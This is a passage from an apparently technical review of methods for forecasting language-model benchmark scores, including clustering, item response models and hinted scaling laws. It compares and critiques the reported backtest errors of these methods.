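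This correction changes with scale, so it harms a forecast more than a constant one would. Suppose the second model in a series has the losses of 1 and 3, and each model has half the losses of the one before it. The first model then has losses of 2 and 6 and an average pass rate of 6.9%. A single Apple-type curve through 6.9% and 20.9% forecasts 58% for the model two steps after the second. The true average is 63%, which separate curves for the two halves would forecast exactly.

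The single curve is too low here, but it was much too high on the imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items, where the small models had improved only on the easy ones. So mixed difficulty can bias a forecast in either direction, depending on which items are improving in the range used for fitting.

This derivation motivates COD more than it proves that the method works. Many of the test items let a model reason before answering. As on HumanEval, more than one output can then be correct, so the pass rate is no longer e^(−L). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover such items. COD can still work on them because it fits curves to measured scores and never uses the loss.

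### The errors on eight benchmarks

The main baseline is a single exponential curve fitted to each whole benchmark. The table lists the errors, in percentage points, of this baseline and three versions of COD on the 70-billion-parameter model. "Clustering alone" groups the items with the standard K-means algorithm and adds up the groups' forecasts without the mapping. The last column shows the error from using Qwen2-72B's score as the forecast, calculated from the scores Xu and colleagues list for the two models.

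| Benchmark | Single exponential | Clustering alone | COD, no anchor | COD with anchor | Qwen2-72B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.00 | 4.70 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 3.86 | 0.50 | 3.99 | 0.79 | 5.06 |
| BBH | 0.64 | 2.91 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 1.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 1.98 | 2.38 | 1.97 | 3.57 |
| MBPP | 1.75 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 2.42 | 3.60 |
| AGIEval | 6.00 | 5.26 | 4.98 | 1.64 | 5.96 |
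| DROP | 4.11 | 1.08 | 2.86 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-pro | 3.72 | 0.57 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Average | 3.10 | 2.24 | 2.65 | 1.55 | 2.62 |

With the anchor, COD halves the single curve's average error, from 3.10 points to 1.55, and is more accurate on six of the eight benchmarks. Its largest error is 2.68 points, compared with 6.00 for the single curve. Xu and colleagues reported the 1.55-point average at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of an earlier version gives 1.36.

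The other baselines did worse than the single exponential. Predicting the loss first and then the score had an average error of 5.29 points. A power law in several segments averaged 5.17 and was off by 13 points on BBH. The single curve fitted to pass rates averaged 5.02. So 100 attempts per item weren't enough for a good forecast without the clusters, though the comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues scored that curve on the target's pass rate instead of its ordinary accuracy.

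Clustering alone comes closest to isolating the effect of grouping questions. It reduced the average error by 0.86 points, or a little over a quarter, and beat the single curve on five benchmarks, but on BBH its error was more than four times the single curve's.

### What the anchor contributes

Without the anchor, COD's average error is 2.65 points, 0.45 lower than the single exponential's. This lead has a standard error of about 0.44 because the difference varies widely across benchmarks, and one target model and eight benchmarks can't establish an advantage that small. The anchor accounts for the other 1.10 points of COD's improvement, or about 70% of it.

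The anchor helps because it shows how a model of the target's size performs on the items COD discarded. Qwen2-72B's scores differ from the target's by only 2.62 points on average, so copying them would have beaten the single exponential and matched COD without the anchor. COD with the anchor is still better than the copied scores or COD alone, which suggests that the clusters and the anchor complement each other.

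Xu and colleagues also added the anchor, Qwen2-72B, to the points used to fit the single exponential. The average error fell only from 3.10 to 3.08. They argue that the relationship between scores on the kept items and on the whole benchmark is similar across model families, while the relationship between compute and scores isn't. That gives the mapping a real advantage over a plain compute curve, which has to treat the anchor's training compute as equivalent to the target's. The same assumption hurt the pooled curves of Ruan and colleagues.

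The anchor isn't strictly a leak, since Qwen2-72B is not the held-out model. But the result with the anchor applies only to developers catching up with existing models, because a developer training the largest model in the world can't find an anchor. If nobody has yet built a model with the ability being forecast, the relevant error is the one without the anchor.

That error also depends on the type of curve used for the mapping. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues used a fourth-degree polynomial, and COD without an anchor missed by 3.96 points on average, worse than the single exponential's 3.10. The published version replaced the polynomial with a more flexible curve made of joined cubic pieces and also changed some of the clusters.

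### Clustering algorithms and curve shapes

The published version also compares five clustering algorithms. The "improved" variants of K-means and MeanShift add a maximum distance from the cluster centre.

| Clustering algorithm | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 3.44 | 6.27 |
| K-means | 3.06 | 8.99 |
| Improved K-means | 2.82 | 5.56 |
| MeanShift | 2.51 | 4.90 |
| Improved MeanShift (used in COD) | 1.55 | 2.68 |

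DBSCAN joins neighbouring dense regions, so its clusters can contain very different items. Xu and colleagues report its average error as 6.43 and its largest as 4.36, but an average cannot exceed the largest value. The eight individual errors average 3.44. The misplaced 6.43 is also DBSCAN's error for AGIEval on the kept items.

With plain K-means, the full method has almost the same average error as a single curve, 3.06 against 3.10. Most of that error comes from BBH, where the forecast is off by 8.99 points. The "clustering alone" version also uses K-means, but it is off by only 2.91 points on BBH. On GSM8K it is off by 4.70 points, while the full method with K-means is off by 0.00. The same clustering algorithm can therefore give very different forecasts depending on the other steps in the method.

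Improved K-means produced the tightest clusters, or tied for the tightest, on all eight benchmarks, yet its average error was nearly twice that of improved MeanShift, so similarity within clusters isn't all that matters. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger error to having to choose the number of clusters in advance. Their own algorithm, improved MeanShift, finds that number from the distance limit. This may well make it better, but the evidence for preferring it is its error on the target, which a forecaster wouldn't have known beforehand.

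The shape of the curve matters at least as much. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the formula and repeated the forecasts on BBH, MATH and MMLU-pro. The average error across the three was 0.88 points with the complete formula, 3.14 without the upper limit c, 6.40 without the guessing score g, and 5.25 without either.

The single exponential's average error on the same three benchmarks was 2.74, so clustering with a slightly worse formula would have been less accurate than the single curve. The paper calls the baseline an exponential-based scaling law but does not specify whether it had both g and c. If it lacked one of them, some of the improvement credited to clustering would actually come from the formula. Testing a single curve with all four parameters would settle the question.

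Lucky guesses influence how items are grouped much less in COD than in Slice-and-Sandwich, because a pass rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of at most 5 points. But COD keeps only clusters that improve in the small models, so it will favour those that improved partly by chance, and their curves will tend to be too steep. This filter still probably does more good than harm, since forecasts got much worse when Xu and colleagues kept every cluster. Loosening any one of the filter's three thresholds made little difference.

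### A mixture-of-experts model and a final phase of training

If difficulty is a property of the questions themselves, a developer could find the clusters once and reuse them for other models. Xu and colleagues tested this by applying the clusters from the ordinary models to a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each word fragment.

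COD's average error over seven benchmarks was 3.11 points, against 3.95 for the single exponential. Xu and colleagues conclude that the clusters transfer well between types of model, but COD did worse on four of the seven:

| Benchmark | Single exponential | COD |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| MATH | 1.43 | 1.72 |
| BBH | 3.88 | 5.29 |
| TriviaQA | 1.72 | 0.27 |
| MBPP | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| AGIEval | 7.79 | 0.57 |
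| DROP | 2.21 | 5.24 |
| Average | 3.95 | 3.11 |
| Average without AGIEval | 3.31 | 3.53 |

AGIEval accounts for the whole lead. It is the only benchmark whose removal reverses the order. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, COD with the anchor still leads without AGIEval, with an average error of 1.54 points against 2.68 for the single exponential.

Xu and colleagues suggest that forecasts are less accurate when the models used to find the clusters differ from the target model. That is plausible, since two items that improve together in one type of model may not do so in another. Reusing clusters would avoid repeated attempts, but it may therefore lose the accuracy that was the reason for using clusters.

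A separate test covered the final phase of training, when many developers switch to higher-quality data. ByteDance trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another trillion word fragments of such data, and the small models on proportionate amounts. COD's average error was 2.18 points, but the test included no single-curve forecast for comparison.

COD's largest error, 4.76 points, was on TriviaQA. It forecast 79.3%, but the large model's score rose from 80.7% to 84.1%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the new data may not help on this benchmark, making the small models' scores erratic. But the new data or the extra training evidently helped the large model, and the small models' results did not show this.

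### Items that no small model solves

On some items, all the small models fail every attempt. Xu and colleagues remove these items before clustering because scores of zero don't show when a larger model will start to succeed. If kept, the items could also end up in clusters with hard but solvable ones and make those clusters' curves too low.

COD therefore never forecasts when an unsolved item will emerge. It uses the mapping to infer how much these items contribute to the score. The small models provide little evidence for this inference because, by definition, they all score zero on the removed items. The inference depends instead on the requirement that the mapping reach 100% and on the anchor, if there is one.

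Suppose COD keeps 77% of a benchmark's items, as it did on MATH, and the small models never solve any of the rest. A small model that gets 40% of the kept items right then scores 31% on the whole benchmark. COD forecasts that the target will get 60% of the kept items right. If the target also solves none of the rest, its full score will be 46%. If the mapping instead runs in a straight line from the small model's scores to 100% on both, the forecast is 54%. The small models' results fit both full scores equally well.

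The errors on MATH fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues found that COD dropped many hard MATH problems with near-zero scores, and the anchor reduced the error on MATH from 3.99 points to 0.79. On MMLU-pro, where COD kept 94% of the items, the anchor made almost no difference.

The sampling settings probably increased the number of unsolved items. At each step, the models sampled only from the most likely word fragments that together made up 70% of the probability. If a model gives 75% to a wrong one-word answer and 5% to the right one, it will give the wrong answer on all 100 attempts. Without that restriction, it would get about five right. PassUntil's much larger number of attempts wouldn't help under this setting, because the right answer could never be sampled.

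The kept items must already be improving in the small models. The test therefore mostly measures how well COD predicts how a rise continues once it has begun, although Xu and colleagues present COD partly as a solution to emergence. This is still useful, because several of the single-curve forecasts missed by failing to predict how quickly a rise would slow down.

Xu and colleagues write that COD forecasts poorly for target models of around 10 billion parameters, where the models used for fitting might have at most 2 billion. Models that small leave too many items unsolved or only just solvable, which makes it hard to measure the items' difficulty and sort them into clusters. For these targets, the researchers recommend methods that extrapolate each item separately, such as PassUntil.

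## Item response models and models stronger than any seen before

Fitting a separate curve to every question, as PassUntil does, requires some successes on each one. COD avoids this requirement by pooling questions into clusters. Item response models are a compromise between the two. They give each question its own difficulty but use one measure of a model's ability for all questions, so answers to easy questions help to forecast answers to hard ones. This works only if the forecaster knows how hard the questions are, which is a problem when the target model is stronger than every model tested so far.

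### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory comes from psychology and human testing. Applied to AI, it treats a language model as a test-taker and gives its probability of answering an item correctly as

p = σ(d(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, d, determines how quickly that chance changes with ability around that point. On an item with z = 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of 27%, 50% and 73% if d = 1, and 5%, 50% and 95% if d = 3.

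The simplest version, 1PL, gives every item the same discrimination, while 2PL lets discrimination vary between items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), fitted discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten within each of eight safety benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected 1PL on all eight.

Researchers first calibrate the items by collecting many models' answers and finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most likely. A new model then needs to answer only some of the items, because its results on items of known difficulty are enough to estimate its ability θ. An adaptive test picks each item to suit the current estimate of θ. An item's information about θ is d²p(1 − p), so an item the model is almost certain to pass or fail reveals very little.

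The imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items follows this formula, with ability equal to log compute, d = 2, and difficulties of 0 and 4. A forecaster who knew those difficulties could measure the small models on the easy items alone and forecast the second rise correctly. But the forecaster would first need some way to learn the hard items' difficulty.

### Ranking training data with item curves

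Truong and colleagues turn this into a forecasting method by assuming that ability θ rises linearly with log compute x, so that θ = a + bx. In their data the relationship is close to linear on all ten benchmarks. The chance of a correct answer to item j then reaches 50% at x = (zⱼ − a)/b, and the benchmark forecast is the average of the item curves. Once the items are calibrated, forecasting a new series of models requires fitting only a and b, however many questions the benchmark has.

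They tested the method on a collection of models built for choosing training data. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 data mixtures in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The test had four steps:

1. Pick five of the 25 mixtures at random and calibrate the items on the answers of models trained on them.
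2. For the other 20 mixtures, estimate each model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark.
3. For each of these mixtures, fit the line from log compute to ability on the smaller models and extend it to 1 billion parameters.
4. Average the item curves and rank the mixtures by the result.

The researchers repeated this with larger and larger models in the fit and averaged the results over five random choices of calibration mixtures. They describe using 50 questions per benchmark as a 99.9% reduction, but the total over ten benchmarks is 500 questions, a 98.7% reduction.

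The score is decision accuracy, the share of pairs of mixtures for which the forecast picks the one with the higher accuracy at the target size. Twenty mixtures make 190 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Suppose three mixtures actually score 40%, 42% and 45%, and the forecasts are 60%, 66% and 64%. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so decision accuracy is 67%, even though every forecast is about 20 points too high.

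Decision accuracy gives a pair separated by 0.1 points the same weight as one separated by 10, even though chance partly determines the order of some close pairs. Magnusson and colleagues trained every 1-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some mixtures on most benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues compared their method with the traditional two-step fit, which uses loss as the intermediate step. They ran both methods on accuracy and on a continuous metric, the probability of the correct answer adjusted for the answer's length. The table compares the two methods on the continuous metric. The paper plots the results but doesn't list the numbers.

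| Benchmarks | Item response model against the aggregate fit |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, MMLU | Level |
| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | Item response model better |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No usable trend from the item response model |

Truong and colleagues attribute the three failures to the similarity of the items. The standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. This similarity explains why the item response model had no advantage on those benchmarks, but not why it found no trend. With identical items, the model reduces to a single sigmoid, which should do about as well as a curve fitted to whole-benchmark scores. The better explanation is that each item carried so little information about ability that 50 weren't enough to measure it.

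Truong and colleagues write that neither of their two approaches found a reliable trend on HellaSwag. This is odd, because Magnusson and colleagues ranked the mixtures on that benchmark without fitting any curve. They got more than 80% of the pairs right by comparing the answer probabilities of small models with 0.01% of the target's compute.

Truong and colleagues' comparison therefore lacks an important baseline, which is ranking the mixtures by the accuracy of small models. For the average of the ten benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking the mixtures by the accuracy of their 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order for a target with about 44 times as much compute. None of the eight aggregate scaling laws they tried made better decisions for the same compute. An item response model that beats a two-step curve might still lose to this ranking.

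### Answer probabilities or item parameters?

Truong and colleagues also fitted item response models to right-or-wrong answers, which helps separate the effect of the continuous metric from that of the item parameters. On the two ARC benchmarks and MMLU, the gain came from the probabilities. The aggregate fit to probabilities did as well there as the item response model fitted to probabilities, and both beat the item response models fitted to right-or-wrong answers.

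The right-or-wrong version has a further handicap. Like the two-parameter sigmoid, its curves start at zero, not at the score from guessing.

An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues, which used different models, supports the same conclusion. They tracked models through training and compared estimated ability with plain accuracy, using 100 questions for each. Estimated ability fluctuated about a third less than accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. But when the item response model used right-or-wrong answers, estimated ability still rose suddenly and was hard to predict, as accuracy was. Using answer probabilities instead made the curve smooth, but so did averaging those probabilities over 50 questions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the item response model was no more accurate or stable than that average.

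Probabilities help calibration because each one gives much more information about an item's difficulty than a right-or-wrong answer does. If a model of ability 0 gives the correct answer a probability of 12%, a 1PL item must have a difficulty of about 2, whereas a single wrong answer would fit almost any difficulty above zero. In a simulation with 100 items, Truong and colleagues recovered the 1PL difficulties almost perfectly from the probabilities of two models, but needed at least 64 models when they used right-or-wrong answers.

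The simulation made this look easier than it is. Its probabilities followed the item response formula exactly, apart from random errors of about one percentage point. Measuring a pass rate that precisely would take up to 2,500 attempts per item. Real probabilities may not follow the formula. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, fitted item response models to option probabilities and to right-or-wrong answers, and the version fitted to right-or-wrong answers predicted held-out responses better. The paper suggests that the option probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

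On the four benchmarks where the item response model forecast more accurately, both methods used probabilities, so the metric can't explain the difference. The item parameters might explain it, but the methods differed in other ways too. The item response model used information from the five calibration mixtures, and it predicted ability directly from compute, while the aggregate fit predicted loss first. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting loss first roughly tripled the error of an aggregate forecast. A fairer comparison would use one sigmoid fitted directly to the average probability, but Truong and colleagues report no such test.

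### Ranking small models is not forecasting stronger ones

The target models in this test are small. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion word fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 20.8 in log compute, roughly 1/500 of what the largest GPT-3 took. Magnusson and colleagues also chose benchmarks that suited models of this size, and their models beat trivial performance on all of them except BoolQ. So the test included few, if any, cases of an ability about to emerge.

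The most successful version of the method also forecasts the average probability of the correct answer rather than accuracy. The researchers check whether this probability ranks the mixtures in the same order as their accuracies do. A correct ranking is enough for choosing training data, but a safety team that wants to know whether a model will score 10% or 60% would still have to convert probabilities into accuracy.

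The calibration very probably included models of the target size, because Truong and colleagues drew the five calibration mixtures from the full set of checkpoints and describe no step that removed the 1-billion-parameter models. A developer who has trained five models of the target size and wants to compare 20 other mixtures could calibrate the same way, but one training the first model of a new size couldn't. The researchers also acknowledge that they need item difficulties from earlier models' responses, which limits the method to established benchmarks.

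In their most interesting experiment, they divided each benchmark into easy and hard questions, estimated each model's ability from the easy ones, and used the calibrated difficulties to predict its scores on the hard ones. The predicted curves followed the real ones closely, both within OpenBookQA and from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge. Such predictions would reveal a coming rise on hard questions, but they have the same limitation, because they relied on difficulties measured from other models' answers to those questions.

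Difficulties don't always carry over to a new setting, either. In the earlier draft, Truong and colleagues compared difficulties from a public leaderboard with their own estimates from repeated attempts. The two sets agreed well on three of six benchmarks but not on the other three, probably because the models had answered under different conditions.

### When the target is stronger than every calibration model

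Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1, and three models, with abilities of −1, 0 and 1, each try it once and fail. The probability of three failures is 61% if the item's difficulty is 2, 93% if it is 4, and 99.9% if it is 8. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the difficulty is infinite, and the data hardly distinguish between 4 and 8. A much stronger model, with an ability of 5, would have a 95% chance of solving the item at a difficulty of 2, 73% at 4, and 5% at 8. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on what the forecaster assumed about difficulty beforehand.

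Researchers often leave such questions out. In a separate experiment on repeated attempts, Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low pass rates, as both OpenAI and Xu and colleagues had done. But a stronger model has the most room to improve on those questions.

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods for estimating a model's benchmark score from a few of its answers. They measured how well the methods work when this target model is stronger than the models used for calibration. The tests covered 18 language benchmarks and ImageNet, an image-recognition test. Each method had the calibration models' results on every item and the target's results on 50.

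They ran the test in two ways. For ordinary targets, they calibrated on a random 75% of the models and estimated the scores of the rest. For stronger targets, they calibrated on the lower-scoring half and estimated the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Ordinary targets | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
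| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression from 50 random answers to the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Average of 50 random answers, with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The item response model was more accurate than the plain average for ordinary targets but slightly less accurate for stronger ones, where using the calibration data slightly reduced accuracy. Regression did far worse on the stronger targets, probably because it was fitted only to low-scoring models. The item response formula handles them better than regression because it can give a model an ability beyond the calibration range, and the predicted scores still rise sensibly.

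The only method that beat the plain average on stronger targets uses the calibration models cautiously. It predicts the target's result on every item from the calibration models' results, and then computes

estimate = average of the 50 answers + ((N − 50)/N) · (average prediction for unseen items − average prediction for seen items)

where N is the number of items. If the 50 sampled items happen to be easier than the rest, the correction lowers the estimate. Bad predictions add some noise, but they don't push the estimate consistently in one direction. This method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though it reduced the error by only 13% on average. Asking the target 50 more questions was better, since the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points.

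The error from calibrating on weaker models is clearer with 200 answers from each target, because sampling noise is lower. The plain average had an error of about 2 points on both ordinary and stronger targets, while the item response model's error rose from 1.3 points on ordinary targets to 3.0 on stronger ones. Some of that increase may come from the choice of questions, which the item response method also based on the weaker models' answers.

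All of the methods used some of the target model's own answers, so their errors aren't forecast errors. Someone forecasting a model that hasn't been trained yet has no such answers and has to estimate its ability from compute, which adds more error. The result is therefore discouraging for item response forecasts of new frontier models, because the item response parameters did worse here than a plain average even with direct evidence about the target's ability.

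Something besides the target's strength may contribute to the problem. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how much more often each target and the calibration models were right and wrong on the same items than expected from their scores. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error was larger when this agreement was lower. An item response model with a single ability assumes that the same items are hard for stronger and weaker models. If the order of difficulty is different for a new model, difficulties measured on weaker models will be wrong for it, however precise the measurements are.

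### Few models and many questions

Human testing usually has thousands of test-takers, while a benchmark may have thousands of items and only a few dozen models. To study the consequences, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of fitting item response models in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They simulated answers under 18,000 conditions, taking item parameters and spreads of ability from six widely used benchmarks. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

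Models used for forecasting are likely to cause both problems. There are usually few of them, and their abilities cluster because developers train models in a handful of sizes. Truong and colleagues had 6,612 checkpoints, but many were snapshots of the same training run, so they provide much less evidence than 6,612 independent models would.

Before the emergence point, the forecaster also has very few correct answers to work from. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures an item's information as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that solve it, and requires an average of at least 0.3 across the benchmark. If every item had the same p, at least 8% of the models would have to solve each one to meet this threshold. An item scores only 0.04 if 1% of models solve it, and zero if none do. A benchmark on which all the small models score near zero would therefore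 fail the check.

A common way to keep the estimated difficulty of an unsolved item from going to infinity is to add a prior, an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before seeing any answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* adds priors because it has few models for many items. However, the estimated difficulty of an unsolved item then reflects the prior more than the data, so a different prior would give a different forecast of when models will solve it.

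### Estimating difficulty from human time

Researchers could also estimate a task's difficulty from how long it takes people. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a 2PL model to the results of many AI systems on long tasks such as programming and cybersecurity. The research organisation METR had estimates of how long people take for 170 of the tasks. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with the fitted difficulty, which explained 81% of its variation. People took about 2.26 times as long for each additional unit of difficulty.

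Liu and colleagues then took the best model from each two-month period and converted its ability into the length of task it would complete with 50% probability. This length doubled about every six months. They fitted the trend line to all the models, with none held out for testing, so what they call a forecast isn't a backtest.

They did hold out some human times. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, 92% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the real times. They had first removed every challenge that no model solved, because their estimate of its difficulty would have been unreliable.

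A forecaster could use the same relationship to estimate an unsolved task's difficulty from the time it takes people. A task that takes people ten times as long as another would be about 2.8 units harder. To backtest this method, the forecaster would calibrate on older models only, estimate the unsolved tasks' difficulties from human times, and predict which of them newer models would solve. Liu and colleagues didn't try this. Small errors in difficulty could matter a lot. They report a discrimination of 3.9 for METR's tasks, so overestimating a task's difficulty by one unit would turn a true 50% chance of success into a forecast of 2%.

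## More signal per question: hinted benchmarks and token-level losses

When every small model fails a question, neither sorting questions nor fitting item parameters can show how hard it is. Two methods from 2026 try to get more signal from the models. Hinted scaling laws give the small models part of a question's solution and measure how much help they need. Neural Neural Scaling Laws, or NeuNeu, uses a model's loss on hundreds of thousands of individual word fragments, while most methods use only the average loss. Neither method fits a separate curve to each question, so both test how much forecasts improve from better measurement alone.

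### Three kinds of hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues turn a benchmark into a series of easier versions, each with a hint level H. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the beginning of a worked solution. H is the share shown, from 0 to 1.
- Masking shows pieces from all over the solution and hides the rest. H is again the share shown.
- Logit mixing brings in a teacher, a more capable model that has read the solution. A language model chooses each word fragment by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. This method adds H times the teacher's logits to the model's own, so the teacher increasingly decides what to write as H grows.

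For truncation and masking, the solution ends before the final answer, even at H = 1. Otherwise the model could copy the answer, and masking would mostly measure how often the answer was visible.

### A curve in two directions

Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, so the researchers describe compute and hints with a single formula:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

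C is the model's scale, which for Delphi is log compute. F is the floor, and L and A are the sigmoid's lower and upper limits. β₁ sets how much compute helps, β₂ sets how much hints help, and β₃ positions the curve. The forecaster fits these six parameters to the small models' scores at all hint levels, then sets H to zero to predict a larger model's score.

This can work even when every small model is at the floor without hints. Suppose F is 2%, L is 0 and A is 1, and the forecaster has two models with log computes of 20 and 21. Both score about 2% without hints, but hints separate them:

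| Log compute | Half hint | Full hint |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7% | 50% |
| 21 | 18% | 82% |

The smaller model's log-odds are −3 with half a hint and 0 with a full one, so a full hint adds 6. Without hints the model would be at −6, a score of 0.25%, which is too low to detect above the floor. The larger model's log-odds are 1.5 with a full hint, so each unit of log compute adds 1.5. A model with a log compute of 23, three units above the smaller model, should then be at −6 + 3 × 1.5 = −1.5 without hints, a score of 18%. The unhinted curve leaves the floor at a log compute of 21.4, so the forecaster can estimate the emergence point before either model reaches it.

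The calculation assumes that compute helps as much without hints as with them. If an extra unit of log compute were worth only 1 without hints, the larger model would score 4.7%. If it were worth 2, the score would be 50%. We can't tell which value is right from the small models' unhinted scores, because they are all at the floor.

If the assumption holds, lines of equal accuracy on a chart of compute against hint level should be straight and parallel. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the Delphi models roughly follow this pattern. The largest departures for masking and truncation are near the floor, the part of the chart that matters most for an unhinted forecast. With logit mixing, the lines are close to parallel.

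Hints could also reveal that a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. In the imaginary benchmark of easy and hard items, suppose a full hint were worth four units of log compute on every item. The largest small model, at x = 1, would then score 50% with a quarter of a hint, 56% with half and 94% with all of it. Those are the unhinted scores of models at x = 2, 3 and 5, so testing a single small model with different amounts of hint would show both the plateau and the second rise. The joint law would still smooth over the plateau because it uses one sigmoid for the whole benchmark, but a forecaster could instead fit the law separately to groups of items.

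### Forecasts for five large models

The main backtests cover five combinations of models and benchmarks: the Delphi series on GSM8K, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. For each combination, van Adrichem and colleagues used the smallest models to forecast the scores of the largest, then repeated the test with more models in the fit, for a total of 19 tests. Their hinted forecast is the average of one forecast from masking and one from truncation. The baseline is a two-parameter sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores.

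The hinted forecast was closer than the sigmoid in 17 of the 19 tests. Across the Delphi models and the other families, hinting cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The difference was largest when the fit used only two Qwen2.5 models. In that test, the sigmoid's forecast of the largest model's AIME score was off by 88.2 points and the hinted forecast by 3.0. However, the 19 tests cover only five large models, so the 17 wins are weaker evidence than they would be with 19 different targets.

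The cleanest test uses the Delphi models, which Marin trained with one recipe at 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Marin reports that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs. A hinted law fitted to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs forecast the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points. The ordinary sigmoid's forecast was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

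Averaging masking and truncation forecasts worked on Delphi partly through luck. In extrapolations beyond tenfold, masking forecasts were substantially too low and truncation forecasts too high by a substantial margin, so the errors offset each other. They may not do so for another model family. Truncation also helped the weak models little. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution.

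Logit mixing works better for weak models because the teacher can write much of the answer. For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an outside model with the same tokenizer. The researchers presented the worked solution as the teacher's own previous answer and asked it to solve the problem another way. Across nine fitting sets, the forecasts for the largest Delphi model were off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most.

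### The effect of training each small model again

Those accurate forecasts needed extra training runs. Two models with the same size, data and compute can differ because each training run starts from random settings, controlled by a number called a seed. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained the model two more times at each of Delphi's seven smallest compute budgets, trained three models at each of two new budgets, and averaged the scores at each budget. Logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points with these extra runs and 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget.

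In the worked example, one lucky run of a small model can nearly double the forecast. If the model with a log compute of 21 scored 86% with a full hint, instead of the 82% a typical run would score, the estimated gain per unit of log compute would rise from 1.5 to 1.8. The forecast for the large model would then rise from 18% to 35%. Averaging three runs reduces this kind of error by a factor of about 1.7.

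The 20 extra runs used at most about 6% of the compute of the largest Delphi model, so a developer could easily run them. But much of logit mixing's lead seems to depend on them. Without them, its average error of 10.2 points isn't far below the ordinary sigmoid's 12 and 13, although those two figures come from individual cutoffs.

The result also matters for other backtests. Xu and colleagues had one training run at each model size, and the snapshots they averaged all came from that run, so averaging could not remove chance differences between runs. A difference of a point or two between forecasting methods could disappear if someone retrained the small models. Even the Delphi test has only one model at 10²³ FLOPs, so part of any remaining error may be due to chance in that model's training.

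### Why the loss alone was not enough

The loss on a worked solution improves while accuracy is still at the floor, and it requires no hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore tested a two-step forecast of GSM8K accuracy:

loss(C) = L∞ + A · 10^(−αC)

accuracy = σ(b₀ + b₁ · loss)

Here the loss is in bits per byte of the worked solution, L∞ is the level it approaches with unlimited compute, and A, α, b₀ and b₁ are fitted constants. Fitting both steps to the small Delphi models gave an essentially flat forecast at zero, which missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points, depending on the cutoff. The second step has the same problem as the plain sigmoid, because the relationship between loss and accuracy has to be fitted to models whose accuracy is always near zero.

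Marin avoids this problem by learning the second step, from loss to accuracy, from outside models that already do well on the benchmark. With eleven such models, van Adrichem and colleagues got a good curve for this step, but long-range forecasts were still poor. The largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the curve, so a small error in its forecast loss becomes a large error in accuracy. The outside models must also be stronger than the target model, so a developer at the frontier has none to use, and the same is true of Xu and colleagues' anchor.

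Delphi's losses are fairly predictable. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a backtest on 88 Delphi runs, in which a general-purpose prediction model learned from the 81 runs with at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the final loss of the other seven on a broad collection of text. Its average error was 0.009 nats (a unit of loss), half that of Marin's own earlier forecast. But a forecaster could know the large model's loss on general text very precisely and still not know its GSM8K score. Hinted scores avoid the need to convert loss to accuracy because they are already accuracies on the benchmark.

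### Better data or a more flexible curve?

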